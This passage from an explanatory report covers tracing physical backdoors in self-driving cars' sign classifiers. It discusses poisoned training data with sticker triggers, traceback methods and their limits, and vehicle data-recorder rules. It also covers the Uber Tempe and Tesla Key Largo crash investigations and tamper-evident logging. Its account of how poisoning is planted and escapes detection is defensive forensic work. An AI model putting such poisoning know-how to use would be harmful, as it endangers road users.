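The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that raises the loss for the wrong answer, so a contributor who lowered that loss gets a positive score.

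An honest contributor can also get a high score. If a company photographs mostly speed-limit signs, its changes will make the model more likely to answer "speed limit" for any picture. The server therefore calculates a second score using a random picture instead of the recorded one. The honest company scores high on both, while the attacker scores high mainly on the recorded picture. The program groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and flags as attackers the groups whose second score is low relative to the first.

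Jia and colleagues report that this accurately identified the malicious contributors on five datasets, in experiments that used digital triggers and by default had 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious. They also found that Shan and colleagues' method became less accurate on unbalanced data, even when one developer held all of it. Road-sign collections are often unbalanced because some signs are much more common than others, so the high precision on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to them.

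*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in methods that remove one contributor's data at a time. If two contributors each supplied enough poison to create the backdoor, removing either one leaves the error in place, so the test identifies neither. UTrace instead scores contributors by how closely the gradients from their most relevant images match the gradient from the misclassified image. Because the score doesn't depend on whether removing one contributor would have prevented the error, it is better suited to attacks by a group.

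### Three states of the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises investigations by how much access the investigator has. Full access includes the weights and training data, partial access covers logs and other records from the system in use, and outside access is limited to inputs and outputs. In the paper's example, three parties investigate a financial assistant that recommended a fraudulent product. The company that made the model reaches a conclusion with high confidence, the firm that used it with medium confidence, and the regulator with low confidence. Nobody has yet evaluated this proposal on a set of real investigations.

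Dehghantanha and Homayoun also observe that the evidence that disappears fastest, such as the exact input, is kept only if someone arranged to record it. Training data lasts much longer but usually stays with the developer. An investigator of a physical backdoor can therefore have full access to the model and still lack the most important image.

The table applies the four attribution questions to three such situations. The confidence levels are judgements based on the experiments above, since no study has measured them.

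| Question | Frame, model and training data survive | Only the model and training data survive | Only the vehicle can be queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an object cause the error? | Yes or no, with high confidence | An object could have; low to medium confidence | An object could have; low confidence |
| Was the response planted or accidental? | Medium confidence, higher if the traced labels are wrong | Medium confidence if a scan finds wrong labels | No answer |
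| How did the response enter? | High confidence if the poison is in the dataset | Medium confidence, for whatever backdoor the scans find | No answer |
| Who was responsible? | Low confidence without other records | Low confidence without other records | No answer |

When the misclassified frame survives, the engineers should first run it through the same version of the model. If the error recurs, they can edit out only the sticker and run the picture again. They should also compare the results with those of a model that has no known backdoor. Traceback then gives them a list of training images to examine. If the list consists of stop signs with yellow stickers and the label "speed limit", the evidence from the road and the evidence from the dataset support each other. If traceback finds nothing, they should look at the training contractor or the pretrained model.

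Without the misclassified image, investigators have to find the backdoor before they can trace it. Shan and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of how much harder this is, because they include two methods that don't use that image. One is Spectral Signatures. The other uses Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger, then searches the training data for images that produce similar activations.

| Precision / recall (%) | Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | Real glasses |
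|---|---|---|
| Traceback from the misread picture | 99.5 / 98.9 | 99.5 / 97.1 |
| Spectral Signatures | 95.3 / 92.4 | 43.2 / 67.4 |
| Neural Cleanse and search | 98.7 / 96.6 | 0 / 0 |

Losing the picture hardly matters for the digital square. For the glasses, however, Spectral Signatures would list about 119 photographs, 67 of them clean, and Neural Cleanse found no trigger. A newer scanner might find one. If that trigger were convincing, the engineers could add it to their photograph of the bare sign, check that the model misclassifies the result, and run traceback on this new error.

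Even then, the investigators would have traced only an error they had produced themselves. The model might have a backdoor that responds to yellow stickers, but they would have no evidence that a sticker was on the sign that day. A record of the wrong label the car assigned would help, because if it differed from the backdoor's target label, the backdoor couldn't easily explain the error. A witness who remembered the sticker would also help.

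If the engineers can only query the car's classifier, they have to guess the trigger. Stickers in ten colours, five shapes, four sizes and nine positions already give 1,800 combinations, and each needs several photographs at different distances. A failed search rules out only the objects they tried. Even if one of the stickers causes the error, the engineers can't tell from the classifier's outputs alone whether anyone planted the response.

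An outside investigator sometimes trains a substitute model to imitate the original's answers and then examines the substitute. This is unlikely to help with a backdoor, because if none of the queries contains the trigger, the substitute learns only the normal behaviour.

The vehicle may also have received new software since the error. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a time-stamped record that verifiably links an answer to the exact model version that produced it. Without such a record, a car that passes every test today may be running a different model from the one that misread the sign.

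### From a list of images to a responsible party

Suppose traceback lists 40 stop signs with yellow stickers, all labelled "speed limit", and the developer's records show that they all came through one annotation firm. The list doesn't indicate whether an employee of the firm changed the labels, someone stole an employee's password, or the firm received the pictures from a subcontractor or a public website.

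The engineers can narrow them down by comparing the files with the firm's own copies. If the firm's copies have correct labels, someone probably changed the labels after delivery, and the developer's own servers are the more likely point of entry. If the firm's copies have the wrong labels too, its editing logs may show which account changed them and when. Shan and colleagues write that a successful traceback can identify either the source of the poison or the weak point in the data pipeline where it entered. The developer can then drop an unreliable supplier or secure a server without knowing who the attacker was.

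A supplier's presence on the list isn't enough to justify an accusation. The list in the ImageNet example included about 1,150 innocent images. If these were spread evenly, a supplier that provided 1% of the dataset would have about a dozen of them on the list. The engineers should compare each supplier's share of the list with its share of the whole dataset, and then inspect the images.

Federated learning has the same problem. Jia and colleagues note that a malicious contributor may be a fake account or a genuine participant whose system an attacker has taken over. In the second case, the method correctly traces the poison to a participant who is also a victim of the attack.

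Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could construct an error that traceback attributes to an innocent data provider. They expect this to be difficult and leave it for later research. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports an error is honest, because a false report could incriminate a contributor. Before accusing anyone, the engineers at the junction should therefore be able to show that the frame came from the car and that nobody altered it.

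The upload records need the same protection. If everyone who could add images to the dataset could also edit its upload log, investigators can't use the log to establish which of them added the stop signs. Shan and colleagues regard reliable, tamper-resistant records of where training data came from as an unsolved problem, and they want a person to confirm any finding before it has lasting consequences.

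## What vehicles record and what investigators can recover

Traceback starts from the exact image that the model misclassified, which the car may discard within seconds. Whether investigators can recover it depends on the car's type of recorder, what causes it to start saving, and how much data the manufacturer keeps beyond the legal minimum.

### Recorders built for crashes

Most cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote the US rule for these recorders, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, in 2006. Manufacturers don't have to install a recorder, but any recorder in a new car must meet the standard. A campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told the agency that more than 99% of vehicles already have one.

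The original rule required five seconds of pre-crash data, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, or about 200 readings of each measurement instead of ten. The agency's research had found that five seconds often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections and before cars left the road. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory, and more backup power to save the data if the crash cut the electricity. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change. Large manufacturers must now apply it to a quarter of their vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, so a car sold in October 2026 may still save only five seconds.

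The longer recording would not explain a misread sign. Part 563 covers the car's motion and controls, such as speed, throttle and braking, but does not require camera images, the classifier's labels or the version of the driving software. Suppose the car passes the stop sign at a steady 50 km/h and hits another vehicle 20 metres beyond it. The 40-metre approach from the earlier example and those 20 metres would take 4.3 seconds, so even a five-second recording would include both. It would show that the car never braked, but a distracted human driver would leave the same record.

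If the car gets through the junction safely, the recorder probably saves nothing. Part 563 defines an event as either the deployment of an airbag or similar device, or a physical shock above a threshold, normally a change in speed of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Braking at 9.8 m/s², about the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road, changes the speed by only 5.3 km/h in that time, so an emergency stop would leave no record. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of advice to the British government, warns that even a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not start a recording.

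UN Regulation 160 sets the equivalent standard for cars and vans in countries that apply it. The 2021 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes from the data it covers the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. This protects the driver's privacy, but investigators then need other evidence to connect a recording to a particular junction.

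### Recorders for automated driving

Older recorders can't show whether the person or the software was in control of a self-driving car. Regulators therefore want a second device, the data storage system for automated driving, which Chen and Hynd compare to an aircraft's black box. It records when the automation was on, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it detected a collision or a serious fault. If the software was driving, the manufacturer would be liable, or in Great Britain the company authorised to answer for the system. A court could therefore decide who pays for a crash without anyone finding out why the car misread a sign.

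UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on certain roads, already requires entries of this kind and requires that investigators can tell which software version was running when each entry was made. However, the version identifier that approval authorities use has to change only when an update affects the vehicle's approval. Two slightly different sets of weights could therefore share an identifier even if only one contains a backdoor. The regulation does not require vehicles to record camera images.

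China has its own mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024. A broader UN regulation, number 185, would cover automated driving in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The responsible UN forum adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation becomes law after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

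Regulation 185 matters for backdoors because it covers camera images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment to the draft that made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The forum changed the recording specifications again before the vote, so the final details may differ. In the collision 20 metres past the sign, the seven seconds before the event would cover the whole approach, and the sticker would probably be visible in the images.

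| Rule | What starts a recording | What the recorder must keep | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | A shock above the threshold, or an airbag | Speed, braking and similar measurements | In force; longer recordings from September 2028 |
| UN Regulation 160 | A crash | Similar measurements, without date, time or place | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Handovers, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and faults | Time-stamped entries linked to a software version | In force |
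| UN Regulation 185 | Collisions and other triggering events | Time-stamped entries, measurements and, in the draft, camera images | Open to objections until January 2027 |

A saved image may still differ from the picture the classifier received. The recorder might compress it or save fewer frames than the classifier processes. The engineers would still be able to see a yellow sticker, but the exact pixels that produced the error might be gone. If the archived model classifies the saved image correctly, the engineers won't know whether compression removed the effect or the sticker was harmless.

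GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises UN advice that the recorder should store sensor information and the vehicle's movements during an event such as a collision. The summary doesn't specify whether "sensor information" includes the label the car gave the sign. For a backdoor investigation, the label is nearly as valuable as the image because it shows whether the car classified the sign as "speed limit" or failed to detect it.

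The UN forum has also prepared a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes a recorder that is protected against unauthorised access and manipulation and has an electronic interface for retrieving its data. That protection would help the engineers show that nobody had altered the frame. A country that supports such a regulation still has to write it into its own law.

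Manufacturers can also record more than the law requires. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard from an engineers' association, proposes a minimum set of data and a common format, and notes that the driving system could be the only source of information about a collision. Two well-known crash investigations, neither involving a backdoor, show how much these extra records can matter.

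### The labels before a crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the test system's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
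| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path |

The sensors had therefore detected her in good time. The NTSB found that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, a feature meant to prevent unnecessary emergency braking delayed its response by one second. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management.

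An ordinary crash recorder would have shown the car's speed and the late braking, but not the labels. The investigators had the labels because this was a development vehicle, built to record its decisions so that engineers could improve it. Uber also helped them interpret the logs.

The NTSB could use the labels to explain how the rest of the software reacted, but not why the classifier assigned them. If someone had suspected a backdoor, traceback would also have required the images, the model and the training data.

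### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. A file was the subject of much of the dispute when the victims' side sued Tesla.

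Within minutes of the crash, the car had packaged video and other data, sent them to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. For years the plaintiffs could not get this file, which Tesla maintained it could not find. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered traces of the upload from the damaged car's computer. Tesla later found the file on its servers. It denied having hidden the file and called its handling of the data a mistake. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash.

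The case shows that voluntary recording can preserve much more than a crash recorder does, but that the people who need the data may be unable to get them. Once the car had deleted its copy, a company with a great deal to lose from the data held the only complete version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that outside investigators still have no standard procedure for obtaining evidence from the provider of an AI system.

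A backdoor would complicate the manufacturer's conflict of interest. The manufacturer might want to prove that a saboteur caused the crash, because it would then look like a victim. But it might equally prefer not to reveal that it had bought poisoned data and never checked them. In either case, other parties would want to see the original file instead of the manufacturer's account of it.

### Why a lack of reported attacks proves little

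None of the experiments described earlier involved a car that a customer was driving, and none of the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues document involved an image classifier. This doesn't show that nobody has tried a physical backdoor on the road.

Crash statistics can't confirm whether a backdoor attack has occurred. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, under an order that covers automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. That total doesn't include cars that pass a stop sign without hitting anything. If a car crashes, the report describes the collision but doesn't include an examination of the classifier's training data.

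Two public collections look more promising. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm from AI systems, largely from the news, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking these systems and includes case studies. Both can record an attack only if someone has recognised it as one. ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers, so a case study there does not necessarily mean that a criminal has used the method.

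Suppose that one attack in ten produces an event that starts a recorder, that investigators obtain usable images in half of those cases, and that in a tenth of these somebody goes on to examine the training data and finds the poison. The chance that any one attack becomes a confirmed case is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%. After 100 attacks, the chance of having no confirmed case at all is

$$(1-0.005)^{100}\approx 0.61$$

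If someone initially thought 100 attacks and no attacks were equally likely, learning that there were no confirmed cases would lower their probability of 100 attacks only from 50% to 38%. The figures are invented, and the first may be too high, because an attacker who tests a trigger on a quiet road may cause no crash.

The present reporting system would miss most backdoor attacks, so its records can't show that they are rare. The reason to doubt that they are common is that poisoning a carmaker's data is difficult and there are simpler ways to cause a crash.

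### Which frames to save

Continuous monitoring could close part of the gap. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles in use and report on their performance. But to catch a backdoor, the car must save data from the moments when the backdoor is triggered, and it must select those moments without detecting a fault.

The obvious time to save frames is when a person takes over, because a driver who sees the stop sign and brakes marks the moment of the error. Saving them after a sudden change of label would also help with triggers that someone switches on during the approach, like the fluorescent ink. But a strong sticker may produce "speed limit" in all 29 readings of a sign, so the label never changes. The car can catch this error only by comparing its label with another source, such as the map, another sensor, or other cars' readings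 at the same place the day before. If the other cars run the same classifier and pass the same sticker, only readings from before the sticker went up will differ.

The storage needed depends on what the classifier receives. A classifier that works on a cropped picture of the sign, 64 pixels square with three bytes per pixel, needs about 12 kilobytes for each reading, or 0.36 megabytes for all 29. A car that passed 500 signs a day could keep a month of these pictures, uncompressed, in about 5.3 gigabytes. An object detector works on the whole scene. One uncompressed frame of two million pixels takes 6 megabytes, so 29 frames for each of 500 signs would fill 87 gigabytes a day, and the car would have to choose which moments to keep.

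CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, warns in its statement *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that compulsory storage of non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud costs. Its members have a financial interest, since they would bear some of those costs, but the objection to uploading everything is fair. It has less force against keeping small pictures in the car and sending them only after a complaint. The US argument over crash recorders was similar. Safety campaigners said that longer recordings needed only minor software changes and a little more memory, while suppliers said they would require new capacitors, circuit boards and perhaps new crash tests. NHTSA kept the requirement for longer recordings but gave the industry more time to comply.

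Privacy questions are harder to settle when a vehicle stores more data. Street images show faces, number plates and the routes people take, and a driver could reasonably object to a car that keeps them all. Close-up pictures of signs reveal much less, but their times and locations still show where the car has been. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the UN's draft guidance, under which drivers could see on the vehicle's display when the automation was on, but data-protection rules would limit access to the time stamps.

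In comments to NHTSA, a group from the engineering association IEEE warned that an unauthorised person could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete or copy the data. The group proposed digital keys that would lock the recorder to outsiders but leave it open to the owner and anyone with a legal right to the data. Such keys would not have helped the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, because the car itself deleted the file as part of its normal operation. A simple remedy would be for the car to keep its own copy until the owner agrees to delete it.

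### Keeping the model and the history of its data

Engineers who recover the frame still need the model that misread it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that whoever holds a model hash and digitally sign its weights and training datasets. But a signature doesn't verify what the model learned, and a developer can unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

Archiving models takes little storage. Every car with the same version has identical weights, so the manufacturer needs only one copy of each version for the entire fleet. If the weights take up 200 megabytes and the manufacturer issues 50 versions, the archive comes to 10 gigabytes. The manufacturer would need to make the copy before each update, and each car would need to log the hash of the weights it was running. The hash would distinguish two models that share an approval identifier.

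The history of the dataset needs more care, since the person who planted the poison may also be able to edit the log. One well-established protection is to link the entries. Let *r*ₙ be the *n*th entry, for example "account 12 changed this picture's label from 'stop' to 'speed limit'", and let *H* be a hash function. The log stores with each entry the value

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},\,r_n)$$

Each value depends on the one before, so a person who rewrites an old entry must also recompute every later value. If the developer sends the newest value to an outside body once a day, an investigator can detect the rewriting by comparing the log with the outside body's copies. The outside body learns nothing about the pictures, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. An investigator could not use the log to prove that the person who used account 12 was its owner, or to detect a label that was already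 wrong when the picture arrived.

Privacy law can also conflict with this kind of record. Someone who appears in a training photograph may have the right to make the developer delete it. The developer could keep the log entry and the hash, so investigators would still know who had supplied the photograph and how its label had changed, but they could no longer see whether it contained a yellow sticker.

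### Do vehicle laws require any of this?

The closest existing duty is in UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to manage the risks of cyberattack throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to provide the means for forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. Poisoned training data from an annotation firm would seem to fall within that duty. But the regulation does not say that a manufacturer must keep particular frames, labels or old models, so a company could comply by keeping network logs that would be useless for tracing a sticker.

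ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, deals more directly with the training process. It calls for developers to manage datasets from design through maintenance, which should produce some of the records an investigator would want. It mainly addresses errors and shortcomings rather than sabotage, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it.

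The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have automatic logs and measures against poisoning, the manipulation of training data. It also requires providers to report serious incidents. These duties do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, the official permission to sell a model of car, because those vehicles fall under separate EU laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements, including those on logs and poisoning, but it does not have to consider the duty to report incidents.

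The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it has since amended, contains the relevant rules for fully automated vehicles. For automated cars that still need a driver, the Commission planned to rely on UN Regulation 157, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. A European requirement to keep misread frames or label histories would therefore probably have to be set in these vehicle rules.
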